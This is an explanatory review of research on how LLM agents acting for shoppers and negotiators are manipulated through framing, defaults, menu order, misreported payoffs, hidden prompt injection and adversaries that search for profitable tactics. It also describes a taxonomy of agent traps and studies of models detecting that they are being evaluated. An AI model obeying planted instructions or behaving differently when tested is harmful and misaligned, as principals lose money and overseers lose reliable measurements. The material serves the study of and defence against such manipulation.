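# How LLM agents respond to adversarial manipulation of their options and incentives

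## What does it mean to manipulate an agent's options and incentives?

An LLM agent is a large language model that takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. For example, it can open a shop's website, compare the kettles in stock and buy one, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about them. An agent may also bid in an auction, negotiate a phone bill or move money between funds. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. An adversary is any party, such as a shop, rival bidder or trading partner, that gains by moving the agent's choice away from the principal's interest. An adversary need not be a criminal or break into anything. A shop becomes one when it steers the agent towards a kettle that has a higher profit margin but suits the principal less well.

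Such agents are now consumer products. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill. OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, the same month. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. In a survey cited in Sataua's *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026), only 31% of respondents would let an agent do their shopping, even one that knew their taste. For people who do delegate their shopping, much of the appeal is that they don't have to watch the agent.

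Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a kettle for under $40 from a particular shop. The shop sells a steel kettle for $30 and a copper-coloured one for $38. Both have the same capacity, guarantee and working parts, and she does not care about colour. The shop earns $3 on the steel kettle and $11 on the copper-coloured one.

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a participant, in money or points. If a working kettle is worth $45 to the shopper, her surplus (the worth less the price) is $15 on the steel one and $7 on the copper one. Buying copper is a dominated choice, meaning it leaves her worse off than another available choice, whatever else happens. However long the kettle lasts, choosing copper leaves her $8 worse off and the shop $8 better off. Her outside option is what she gets by refusing the deal. If a second shop sells the steel kettle for $33, her outside option is worth $12,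 and she should refuse the copper kettle even if the first shop has nothing else to sell.

Real purchases are seldom this clean. Give her a mild liking for copper and nobody else can say whether she has lost anything.

Her own approval won't reliably protect her either. Muse shows her the total before it pays, but $38 is within her budget and the kettle works, so she has little reason to object unless she also sees the $30 alternative. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports a further concern from Meta's own executives that people who must approve every small action start to approve reflexively. Muse therefore asks only about the more sensitive actions.

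### Presentation, menu and payoffs

The shop can manipulate the agent by changing how the kettles are presented, which options the agent has, or what the agent gains or loses from its actions.

Presentation covers wording, labels and defaults. The shop might write on the copper kettle's page that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and on the steel kettle's page that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. Both statements report the same rate. Describing the same options and payoffs in different words is called framing. This pair of statements comes from an experiment in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026). The shop could also put the copper kettle in the basket in advance, making it the default, the option that takes effect unless the agent changes it.

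*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines this route precisely. Its software, ABxLab, sits between a shopping site and the agent. When the site is in state *s* and would show the agent an observation *o*, the software applies an intervention function *I*, and the agent receives *I*(*o*) instead. This changes the page the agent sees, but not which actions are possible or what each one does. In the kettle shop, clicking "buy" on the steel model still buys it for $30.

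A change of this kind that shifts choices without removing options or materially changing their payoffs is called a nudge, a term from behavioural economics. Buecheler et al. describe a persuasive cue as a hidden discount because it makes the agent more likely to choose a product, as a lower price would, without the seller having to lower the price. They also found that patterns of susceptibility differ between models. This matters for a product like Dots because, according to Forlini, OpenAI now routes different errands to different underlying models.

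The menu is the set of options that reach the agent, and their order. The shop can change it without altering any description, by listing the copper kettle first and the steel one on the fourth page of results, or by dropping the steel kettle from the results altogether. Moving the steel kettle down the list is technically a nudge, while dropping it is not, because that removes an option. But moving it can have nearly the same effect as removing it. The agent that Cherep and colleagues tested receives only the part of the page currently in view and has to scroll for the rest, with a limit of ten actions, so it may never see a kettle that is for sale.

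Order and wording make up most of what behavioural scientists call choice architecture, the way someone presents options. Different parties may control them. On a marketplace, as Buecheler and colleagues point out, the seller writes the listing while the platform decides the order, so an agent may face two adversaries with different interests.

The remaining route is through payoffs, where an honest offer and a trick can look most alike. Suppose the shop offers a $10 voucher with the copper kettle. If the woman will spend the voucher, copper effectively costs her $28 and the agent should buy it. The shop has changed her incentives, and she is better off. If the voucher expires tonight, or comes as loyalty points she cannot redeem, an agent that counts it at face value makes her pay $8 extra. The shop can also leave the real payoffs alone and misreport them, for instance by claiming that the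 steel kettle carries a $12 handling charge when it carries none. Over many purchases, it can time rewards so that an agent with a memory learns to favour the shop's preferred models.

Researchers do not always distinguish between these routes. The ten "nudges" in ABxLab include free shipping and a buy-one-get-one-free offer, which can make a product a better deal, so an agent that responds to them may be doing its job.

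### Where manipulation shades into something else

A workable definition is that an adversary manipulates an agent when it moves the agent's choice away from the principal's interest by some means other than true, relevant information or a real change in the terms on offer, though both exceptions have borderline cases.

A "best seller" label may be true, and for an agent that knows nothing else about two kettles, it is weak but fair evidence that buyers are content. Buecheler and colleagues therefore separate cues that add information from cues that only restate it. When a cue adds information, such as a claim about thousands of customers, the measured effect reflects both the information and its presentation, so a large effect does not by itself show that the agent made a mistake. When a cue only restates a number, as with the 9 in 10 who keep the kettle, only the presentation can explain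 the shift. Restatements therefore give the cleanest evidence of manipulability, but many of the cues a shop would want to use are claims that add information. Even if a claim is true, it may still be manipulative, since the copper kettle may be the best seller because the shop has listed it first for a year.

Hard bargaining is harder to fence off. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, use a game that makes the quantities plain. Two players divide 100 points, each with a private cost of 30 if they reach a deal, and a player who walks away gets 0. An even split leaves each with a surplus of 20. A counterpart who holds out for 60 keeps 30 and leaves the agent 10, which is a poor result but still better than the outside option of 0, and nobody has done anything improper. A counterpart who gets 95 keeps 65 and leaves the agent with 5 points against a cost of 30, a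 surplus of minus 25. Accepting that split is a dominated choice, since the agent could have left with nothing lost. (One of the six models they tested agreed to splits that bad, on average, against an opponent that automated search had improved for profit.)

Ordinary haggling, some of it dishonest, falls between those two splits. For example, a seller may say that $38 is the final price when it is not, or a buyer may invent a rival quote. Wang and colleagues do not classify these tactics as fair or unfair. They expect a self-interested counterpart to use framing, feigned constraints or selective disclosure whenever these are profitable. They also allow aggressive bargaining as a strategy, and their search keeps any behaviour that raises the opponent's profit.

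Manipulation can be defined by its outcome or by the means used. A definition by outcome doesn't require anyone to read transcripts and label the lies, and it catches tactics that no one thought to list, but it also counts a fair, tough bargain as exploitation. A definition by means avoids this error, but someone has to judge every message. Comparing the outcome with the agent's outside option partly solves the problem. If an agent knew its own costs and the rules but still ended up with less than its outside option, tough bargaining by the other side can't fully explain the result, because the agent could have refused.

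Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads and made to look like an instruction to it. In the kettle shop, this would be an instruction for any visiting agent to buy copper, placed in the page's code where human visitors wouldn't see it. The framed return rate contains no instruction. The agent still pursues its principal's goal, but the framing skews its judgement about which kettle serves that goal. A filter that looks for commands in web pages would therefore miss a sentence about how many buyers keep their kettles.

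Some messages have features of both bargaining and injection. Suppose the counterpart in the 100-point game tells the agent that, under the rules, failure to agree costs each player 50, when it actually costs nothing. An agent that believes this will compare minus 25 with minus 50 and take the deal, reasoning correctly from a false premise. The message resembles the invented rival quote in that it is a lie told to win a better split. But a seller can speak for its own final price, whereas the rules of the game should come from whoever runs it. The counterpart is claiming authority it does not have, which is also how an injection works. A shop assistant does the same when it tells the agent that the checkout accepts automated orders only for featured products. Whether we call such a message bargaining or injection matters less than the fact that the agent could have checked it against a source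 the adversary does not control.

### Choice manipulation among the threats to agents

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) covers a wider range of these dangers. It defines a trap as content embedded in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and it sorts traps into six classes by the part of the agent's operation they target. The kettle examples below do not come from the paper.

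| Class of trap | Target | A version in the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | An order to buy copper, in code that human visitors never see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative-sounding praise of the copper kettle, with no order in it |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False kettle reviews in a reference source the agent consults, or rewards that teach it to prefer copper |
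| Behavioural control | Action | Visible text that overrides the agent's instructions and has it send card details elsewhere |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A signal that sends thousands of agents after the same kettle |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A purchase summary that plays on the woman's haste to win her approval |

Manipulation by wording falls under semantic manipulation, which the paper describes as corrupting reasoning without overt commands. In one study it cites, shopping agents read anxiety-inducing stories before choosing groceries on a budget. They chose less nutritious groceries, although the stories had nothing to do with food prices. Manipulation by reward falls under cognitive state traps, a category in which the paper includes corrupted reward signals. Other kinds of manipulation fit the scheme less well. A shop that lists the steel kettle last has planted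 no content, and a counterpart who haggles message by message isn't much like a web page. The scheme grew out of security research and focuses mainly on hostile documents.

The evidence behind the six classes is also uneven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin's claim on X that "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", but the paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical danger that its authors expect to grow with the number of agents.

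Much of the research on choice manipulation does not involve an adversary. In ABxLab, the researchers put a label such as "best seller" under one of two products, then under the other, and compared the agent's picks with those it made when neither product had a label. No seller stood to gain from this, and Cherep and colleagues say that their nudges are meant to influence an agent, not to attack it. Such experiments show what an adversary could exploit, but they don't show that one has done so, and the effect need not be the same size in a real market. A seller who can try hundreds of wordings and keep whichever sells best should have a larger effect than a researcher who tests ten, but may gain nothing if every rival does the same. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work on commercial search assistants, in which crafted web pages could make an assistant promote one seller's products and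 discredit competitors' products. As more sellers attacked, recommendation rates fell for all the products.

The opponent in Wang and colleagues' work is closer to a real adversary because it keeps whatever tactics earn it more. Their results show that a motivated opponent can find an agent's weaknesses, but laboratory games can't show how often shops, bidders and counterparties are already looking for them.

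## How can researchers tell that an agent has been manipulated?

A single purchase can't show whether an agent bought the copper kettle because of the shop's label or because it already preferred copper. Researchers therefore give the agent the same decision many times, with the label in some trials (the treatment) and without it in others (the control), and count how often it picks the target, the option the label is meant to favour. They assign trials to treatment or control at random, so that no other difference, such as a model update halfway through the week, coincides with the label.

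### From a shifted choice to a number

Suppose an agent buys a steel kettle in 70% of trials and a copper one in 30% when neither has a label. If the researchers labelled only the steel kettle, they would be testing the label on a product the agent already preferred. So they make steel the target, the kettle that gets the label, in half of the trials and copper in the other half. They also assign a target in the control trials, where the agent sees no label. In those trials, the agent picks the target 70% of the time when it is steel and 30% when it is copper. The average is 50%, as it would be for any preference between the two kettles.

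Now suppose the agent buys steel in 98% of the trials where steel has the label, and copper in 82% of those where copper has it. Overall, it picks the target in 90% of treated trials. The label's effect is 90 minus 50, or 40 percentage points.

Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a choice are the share of trials in which the agent makes it divided by the share in which it does not. Here they are 50/50 = 1 in the control and 90/10 = 9 under treatment, so the odds ratio is 9. Near 100% the divisor approaches zero and the ratio explodes, although the agent's behaviour hardly changes:

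| Target chosen under treatment | Change from 50%, in points | Odds ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 49 | 99 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 49.9 | 999 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 50 | undefined | 1 |

The last column shows, in bits, how much the agent's choice reveals about which kettle had the label. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Unlike the odds ratio, this measure cannot grow without limit. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh propose a more general measure in bits as a common unit for comparing influences on AI choices, and apply it to over six million product listings on Etsy.

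The choice of measure can change how susceptible a model appears to manipulation. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested models on a game, first designed for people, in which a player picks one of several baskets of prizes and pays to look inside them. When the game offered one basket as the default, the estimated chance of choosing it rose from 51% to 88% for people and from 33% to 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In percentage points, the model's shift is less than twice the human one (66 against 37), but its odds ratio is almost 29 times as large (201 against 7). The model's odds ratio is also sensitive to single choices. With about 170 default trials per model, a second refusal of the default would cut the odds of choosing it from 169 to 84.

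The odds ratio for a combined group can also be lower than the ratio for each of its subgroups. In the kettle example, it is 21 for steel and 10.6 for copper, but 9 for the two together. ABxLab, the shopping testbed, reports its effects in percentage points and uses odds-based models only as a check.

Random assignment shows that the label caused the shift, but not how. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a pricing experiment in which a model read that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model inferred that competitors' prices had also changed, and its simulated demand at first rose with the price. A "best seller" label on the copper kettle may likewise lead an agent to infer that few people buy the steel one.

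Lin also warns against counting repeated answers as separate participants. A thousand runs on the same pair of kettles can measure one model's response to that pair very precisely, but they give little evidence of how it would respond to toasters or how other models would respond.

### What each kind of evidence proves

A shifted choice proves that the manipulation changed what the agent did, but not that it harmed the principal. In the basket game, the default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, and it was often a good pick. GPT-4o Mini took it almost every time, and its average score rose from 143 points to 180, close to the 184 that perfect play would earn. The published version of the study, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), found that nudges moved models towards both better and worse payoffs. An agent that follows every cue does well as long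 as the cues are good, so scores alone can hide blind compliance, as *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports.

Token probabilities can reveal an influence too weak to change what an agent buys. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes a probability for every possible token, and some providers let researchers read these probabilities. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, use them to calculate "net pull", the probability that a value gains by being the default. Suppose a label cuts the probability of steel from 95% to 60%. An agent that always takes the likeliest option still buys steel, so a count of purchases shows no effect, but a slightly stronger label might change its choice. These probabilities describe an immediate answer,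 and an agent that reasons for several steps may choose differently. Montero-Porras and colleagues switched reasoning off where the models allowed it. They could test only seven models, because others, including Claude and Gemini, did not expose the probabilities.

If researchers know what each option is worth to the principal, they can measure how much money the shift loses her. The woman in the kettle shop loses $8 whenever her agent buys copper, so a label that raises copper purchases from 30% to 82% costs her an average of $4.16 per shopping trip. The same label on steel saves her $2.24. If the researchers average over both targets, as they did to cancel out the agent's taste, the loss shrinks to 96 cents. That average is appropriate for measuring susceptibility, but it understates the damage because a shop that earns more on copper will never label the steel.

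A dominated choice is the strongest evidence of a mistake, since no unusual taste or attitude to risk can explain it. But agents also make such mistakes without being manipulated. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models that run on a single consumer graphics card. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted 10 points out of 100 when refusing would have guaranteed it 40, although nobody was pressuring it. To attribute a mistake to an adversary, researchers again need a control, which Wang and colleagues provide by running the same opponent before and after it has searched for more profitable tactics. Some settings, such as their auction, offer no clearly dominated choice to look for. An agent that bids too little there loses and gets 0, so they look for cases where the opponent wins an item worth 30 for 5 or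 less.

### When a cue only breaks a tie

If two kettles are equally good, a "best seller" label is at least as good a reason to choose one as a coin toss. An agent that always followed the label would show an effect of 50 percentage points without ever choosing a worse kettle. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gives this objection some support by suggesting that agents, like people, use social information as a shortcut to what is appropriate or accurate.

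Some of the largest reported effects of manipulation may be mostly tie-breaking, meaning that a cue sways the agent when it otherwise has little reason to prefer one option. In ABxLab, persuasive cues shifted the choices of OpenAI's o3 by about 8 points when the two products had their ordinary ratings and prices, and by 48 points when Cherep and colleagues made the ratings and prices equal.

Researchers can respond by testing options of unequal value. The basket game sometimes highlighted a prize that was not the most valuable one to check. According to Dolan, people followed such highlights 57% of the time and most models did so 83 to 100% of the time. Even this isn't entirely clear evidence of manipulation, because the highlight made that prize easier to look up, and an agent might reasonably start with the information that is easiest to get.

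Measured losses are stronger evidence of manipulation, because a cue that only breaks ties between equally good options loses the agent nothing. A researcher could raise the price of the labelled kettle a dollar at a time until the agent stopped choosing it. The price difference between the kettles at that point would measure the label's effect in dollars, which is the idea behind the "hidden discount" of Buecheler and colleagues.

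The remaining way to answer this objection is to give people the same trials. If people treat a label as a mild hint and the agent treats it as decisive, the agent isn't choosing as its principal would, even if both choices are defensible. But this mismatch doesn't prove that the agent is wrong, because people can be wrong too. In ABxLab, the human participants saw only the pairs with ordinary ratings and prices, so there is no human data for the matched pairs, where the objection is strongest.

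A rival seller may not care how this argument is resolved. If labels decide between equally good products, whoever writes the label gets the sale, even though the shopper loses nothing.

### Fixed tests and adversaries that search

If a researcher tries ten labels and the most effective one shifts an agent's choices by 40 points, the agent's vulnerability to labels is at least 40 points. It could be higher, because an untested label might have a larger effect. More fixed tests can raise this lower bound but cannot establish an upper bound. Papers often report the average effect across the labels tested, which is usually below the lower bound.

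A learned adversary searches for manipulations that a fixed test does not include. It proposes variations, keeps those that work best and varies them again. Before such a search, Wang and colleagues' bargaining opponent took about half of the available surplus from each of six models, so a fixed test against it would not have revealed a problem. After the search, it took nearly all of the surplus or more. The method also works on images. On their project page, Cherep and colleagues describe using an image-editing model to repeatedly propose plausible changes to images. The optimised images consistently shifted the choices of models that process images, exposing weaknesses that would otherwise have been hard to detect.

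Searching through many manipulations can make a useless one look effective. Suppose an adversary tries 100 useless labels in ten purchases each, and the agent is choosing at random. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one label will appear to win nine or ten times out of ten. Researchers therefore need to test the winning manipulation in fresh trials. Wang and colleagues ran 20 new episodes for each opponent after the search had ended. Their search raises the lower bound on how vulnerable the agents are, but a cleverer or longer one might find something worse.

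The same arithmetic can mislead researchers who aren't acting as adversaries. Lin notes that running a model is so cheap that a team can test dozens of prompts and settings and publish the one that gave a significant result. Researchers can guard against this by committing to an analysis beforehand. Bin Tareaf, for example, publicly deposited his plan about three hours before his first run.

### Threats to validity

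Small changes in wording can make a resistant model compliant. In one of Montero-Porras and colleagues' games, players decide how much to take from a shared resource, and the researchers pre-filled the number 26, which no strategic reasoning supports. GPT-5.4 gave 26 a probability of 27% when the prompt called the value "pre-selected" and 88% when it called it "pre-filled". The result of a test with a single prompt may therefore not hold for other wordings.

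It helps to separate changes in what agents are told from changes in how the information is arranged. In Bin Tareaf's games, changing the information, for instance by giving agents a selfish persona, significantly changed behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Rearranging the same information did so in 8 of 71. But one rearrangement, listing two actions in the opposite order, cut a model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

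Researchers can guard against this by combining each manipulation with several wordings and orders. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) rotated the order of the options and reran two gambling tasks in 19 variants. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) studied the problem directly by changing only the description of seven standard economic tasks and testing whether behaviour under some descriptions predicted behaviour under another.

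Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks among possible answers, can exaggerate or hide an effect. At temperature 1 the model draws answers in proportion to their computed probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. When the choice is a single token, the odds at temperature *T* are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. So a label that raises the probability of choosing copper from 49% to 51% at temperature 1 raises it from 40% to 60% at temperature 0.1, and from 0% to 100% at 0. A label that raises it from 5% to 45% at temperature 1 has no visible effect at 0.

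ABxLab used a temperature of 0.1 where it could and 1 for OpenAI's reasoning models, so some of the differences between its models may come from temperature. The formula is only a rough guide here, because ABxLab's agents write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers can't always equalise temperatures. GPT-5.2, for example, accepts only a temperature of 1 (*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, 2026).

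A poor agent can look robust to manipulation because its choices hardly vary. GPT-4.1 Nano bought the first product it saw so consistently that persuasive cues shifted its choices by only half a point, but ratings and prices barely shifted them either. A near-zero effect from persuasive cues is reassuring only if the agent still responds to things that should matter, such as ratings and prices.

Comparisons with humans often rely on few people. ABxLab recruited 30, who made 50 decisions each, and the cues shifted their choices by 9.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4's choices shifted by 37 points on the same kind of pairs, nearly four times as much. That ratio would be more than seven if the true human shift were 5 points, and about two and a half if it were 15.

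Textbook games raise another doubt, because a model may be repeating results it has read. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. He changed the rules so that refusing earned 40 points. Only one of the twelve models then set its threshold where the new payoff required. Qwen3-32B began to refuse offers of 30 or less but still accepted 33 and 37, which were worth less than refusing. Its cut-off was close to the one known from human experiments. Researchers who used only the original rules could have mistaken this habit for a judgement about payoffs.

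Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found traces of the same distinction in the internal activity of six open-weight models.

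It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's choices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing a model's stated suspicion of a test had at most small effects on its answers. However, a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. A comparison of treatment and control can still be sound if both look equally artificial, but the effect may differ in size in a real shop, where an agent might be less wary of a suspicious label or might take the consequences more seriously.

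Finally, the list of tested models quickly goes out of date. The 2025 preprint on the basket game covered eight, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini. The version published in June 2026 covered fourteen, including models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, and their makers have since released newer ones. Providers may also update a model without changing its name, so Lin treats evidence of reliability as valid only for the version tested. Shops that want to know whether a label works on current agents, and anyone trying to protect those agents, have to run the trials again.

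## How strongly do defaults and suggestions steer agents?

In the basket game, agents and people faced the same nudges, and every response has a score. Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths designed the game for people in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), and Cherep and colleagues turned it into text for language models.

The player sees a table with a row for each type of prize and a column for each basket. The table shows how many points each prize is worth, and these values always add up to 30. Its cells hide how many prizes of each type each basket contains, from 0 to 10 with an average of 5. The player can uncover as many cells as it likes, usually losing 2 points for each, and then picks a basket. If prize *k* is worth *pₖ* points and the chosen basket holds *nₖ* of them, a player who has uncovered *c* cells earns Σ*pₖnₖ* − 2*c*.

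Picking a basket without looking at any cells earns 30 × 5 = 150 points on average. The best possible strategy earns 183.64 points by looking at cells until checking another would use more points than it is expected to gain.

In the default version, the game offers the basket with the most prizes before the player uncovers any cell. Here is a small example, with the hidden numbers filled in:

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 (default) |
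|---|---|---|
| Prizes of type A | 7 | 4 |
| Prizes of type B | 3 | 8 |
| Total number of prizes | 10 | 12 |
| Value if A and B are worth 15 each | 150 | 180 |
| Value if A is worth 24 and B is worth 6 | 186 | 144 |

If the two prizes are worth the same, a player who accepts the default without uncovering any cells gets 180 points, while one who uncovers all four first chooses the same basket and ends up with 172. If A is worth 24 and B only 6, accepting the default earns 144, while a player who spends 4 points uncovering the two A cells finds Basket 1 and earns 182.

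A careful player can tell these situations apart, because the prize values are visible from the start and the instructions explain how the game picks the basket it recommends. The player should accept the recommendation when the values are similar and look for itself when one prize is worth much more than the others.

Of the other three nudges, a suggestion draws attention to a random basket and uncovers its fullest cell for free, either at the start or after the player has made a first choice. Highlighting lets the player inspect cells for one type of prize for 1 point each instead of 3. The "optimal" nudge uncovers six cells in advance, three of them chosen to help the player most, but makes no recommendation.

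### When blind acceptance pays

In the 2025 preprint, people earned an average of 161 points without the default and 175 with it. With the default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku each earned 179.54. Similar skill alone is unlikely to make four models' scores match to a hundredth of a point. They ended up with the default basket in every trial, most likely because they accepted it at once without paying for any information.

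Accepting the default without looking closed 88% of the gap between blind choice and the best possible play, because a basket with many prizes tends to have more of every type, including the valuable ones. The default's average value is the same however the 30 points are divided between the prizes, but the division affects how much a player can gain by looking. When one prize carries most of the points, a few cheap cells will often reveal a better basket, so blind acceptance loses the most points.

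People did slightly worse than the blind acceptors, although the difference was not statistically significant. They accepted the default less often than most models did, but they were no better at judging it, since they accepted it just as often when another basket was better as when the default was best. They had no way of knowing which was true before uncovering anything.

The 88% acceptance rate for people counts everyone who ended up with the default basket, including those who declined it and chose it later. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined the default at the start of every game, unless the prompt included examples of human play, yet it ended up with that basket about 90% of the time. In control games, most models chose the equivalent basket about half the time, so declining the default evidently did not stop it from influencing the choice.

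If the game instead offered the basket with the fewest prizes, an agent that always accepts would earn about 120 points, assuming the numbers of prizes are spread evenly around 5. That is about as far below 150 as 179.54 is above it. Cherep and colleagues did not run this version, but it is closer to what a shop trying to sell a bad product would do.

### Suggestions, cheap information and better information

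Because the game suggests a basket at random, a player who always takes the suggestion should earn about 150 points. The free cell has some value, so it can be sensible to choose the suggested basket more often than the one time in six expected by chance. In the preprint, when the suggestion came early, people chose it 37% of the time, GPT-4o 64% and Claude 3 Haiku 99%. People scored about 172 points with early suggestions and 171 without them. GPT-4o earned 171 without a suggestion but no more than 159 with an early one, a loss of at least 12 points, although the default had raised its score by 17.

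In the fuller June 2026 version, Cherep found that GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people in how often they chose the default or the suggested basket. A few hundred trials can miss moderate differences, so this does not show that the models behaved the same as people. GPT-5 Mini, though also recent, chose the default 99% of the time and took early suggestions significantly more often than people did.

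The timing of suggestions had odd effects. In the published analysis, people took 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones. Some decline makes sense, because a player who has already paid to find a good basket has less reason to switch. But several models still took between 42% and 77% of late suggestions, while o3 Mini took only 7%, even though it took early ones more often than people did. The human benchmark is uncertain, because the preprint estimated the rate for late suggestions at 34%, using a different regression on data from the same experiment.

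Not every model followed every cue. When the cheap cells belonged to the most valuable prize, and so were the obvious place to start, people started there 94% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku was among the models most likely to follow the game when it named a basket, but it barely responded when the game cut a price.

The optimal nudge recommends no basket for an agent to obey, so it separates obedience from the use of information. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) describe the general method in *Optimal nudging*. They model deliberation as a series of steps, each of which takes effort and improves the decision-maker's beliefs. They then list the changes a designer may make, such as reducing the effort some steps take, and define a score for the result, such as the quality of the decision minus the effort spent on it. A program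 then searches for the change with the highest predicted score.

In the basket game, this meant choosing which cells to uncover in advance. People's average scores rose from 163 points with six random cells to 170 when three of the six held extreme values, and to 175 when the method chose those three. GPT-5's scores rose from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 in all three conditions, less than it would have earned by picking blindly, largely because it paid to uncover far too many cells. With the default, the same model scored 179.54.

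The method does not have to help the person choosing. One goal that Callaway and colleagues formalise is to maximise the probability that someone picks a particular option, which the designer can do by making facts in its favour easy to find. In the kettle shop, the designer could use only true statements but put the copper kettle's strong points on the first page and the steel one's three clicks away. Dolan quotes Cherep's view that attacks can potentially be detected and removed, while nudges "will always exist".

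Prompting changed how the models searched more than whether they followed nudges. The researchers separately tried asking models for step-by-step reasoning and showing them 12 games played by people. In the default version, the person accepted the default in three of these games and declined it in three others. With the examples, some models came closer to the human pattern in how many cells they uncovered. Without them, GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered almost no cells, and GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns. Neither kind of prompt reliably removed the models' excess sensitivity to nudges, though more reasoning effort reduced it in some of the newer models.

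The main weakness of this evidence is that the game is artificial. It is a table of text with a known best strategy, unlike the graphical interfaces in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. Its default is also closer to a recommendation with a reason attached than to a pre-ticked box, since the agent must explicitly accept or decline it, and accepting saves the cost of looking.

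### Pre-filled numbers in games with other players

Montero-Porras and colleagues (October 2026) studied defaults that save the agent no effort. The prompt asked for a number between 0 and 30 and showed one already filled in, but the agent had to write out a number whether or not it kept the default. Each model made a single choice, with no feedback and no chance to explain it.

In their first game, four players take tokens from a shared resource, such as a fishery, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, had used the same game with people and give the payoff. A player who takes *x* tokens when the group takes *X* in total earns

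*x*(2.3 − 0.025*X*).

The group earns 2.3*X* − 0.025*X*². This is highest where its slope, 2.3 − 0.05*X*, is zero, so the best total is 46 tokens, or 11.5 each.

A selfish player treats the others' tokens as fixed and raises *x* until another token would add nothing to its payoff. That happens when 2.3 − 0.025*X* − 0.025*x* = 0. If all four players reason this way, *X* = 4*x*, so 2.3 = 0.125*x* and each takes 18.4. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Tokens become worthless when the total reaches 92, or 23 each.

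The researchers pre-filled six different values. The formula gives their consequences:

| Tokens taken | Payoff if all four players take this many | Payoff if the other three take 18 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| 18 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 23 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 26 | −7.8 | 7.8 |
| 30 | −21.0 | 6.0 |

A default of 11 is good for the group, but an agent that is the only one to follow it serves its own principal slightly worse than if it took 26. Montero-Porras and colleagues call 26 indefensible. That is a little strong, because 26 is the best reply when the other three players take 40 tokens between them, and people given no default took about 43 tokens per three players in their first round. The measurement does not depend on whether 26 is defensible, because it accounts for how likely the model was to choose 26 anyway.

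In the second game's prompt, each of four players starts with 50 units in a private account and may contribute up to 30 to a common account. If the contributions total at least 60, everyone keeps what is left in their private account. Otherwise, they keep a tenth of it. If each player contributes 15, the group just reaches the target and each keeps 35. If one player contributes nothing instead, the group misses the target and that player keeps 5. The pre-filled contribution values were 0, 15 and 30.

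For each value, the researchers calculated the net pull, which is the probability that the model chose the value when it was pre-filled minus the probability that it chose the value with no default. A negative net pull means that pre-filling the value made the model less likely to choose it.

The effect depended heavily on the sentence that presented the number. These are the average net pulls across models and defaults:

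| How the prompt describes the number | Shared resource | Public good |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the agent can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and the agent may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, and the agent should select whatever it prefers | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system, and the agent should choose its preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The third and fourth descriptions both invite the agent to follow its own preference, so that invitation alone cannot explain the low figures for the third. The main difference is that the fourth presents the number as the system's advice. In the resource game, the third description gave the lowest average for every default, including the cooperative 11, so it did not help agents resist bad defaults in particular.

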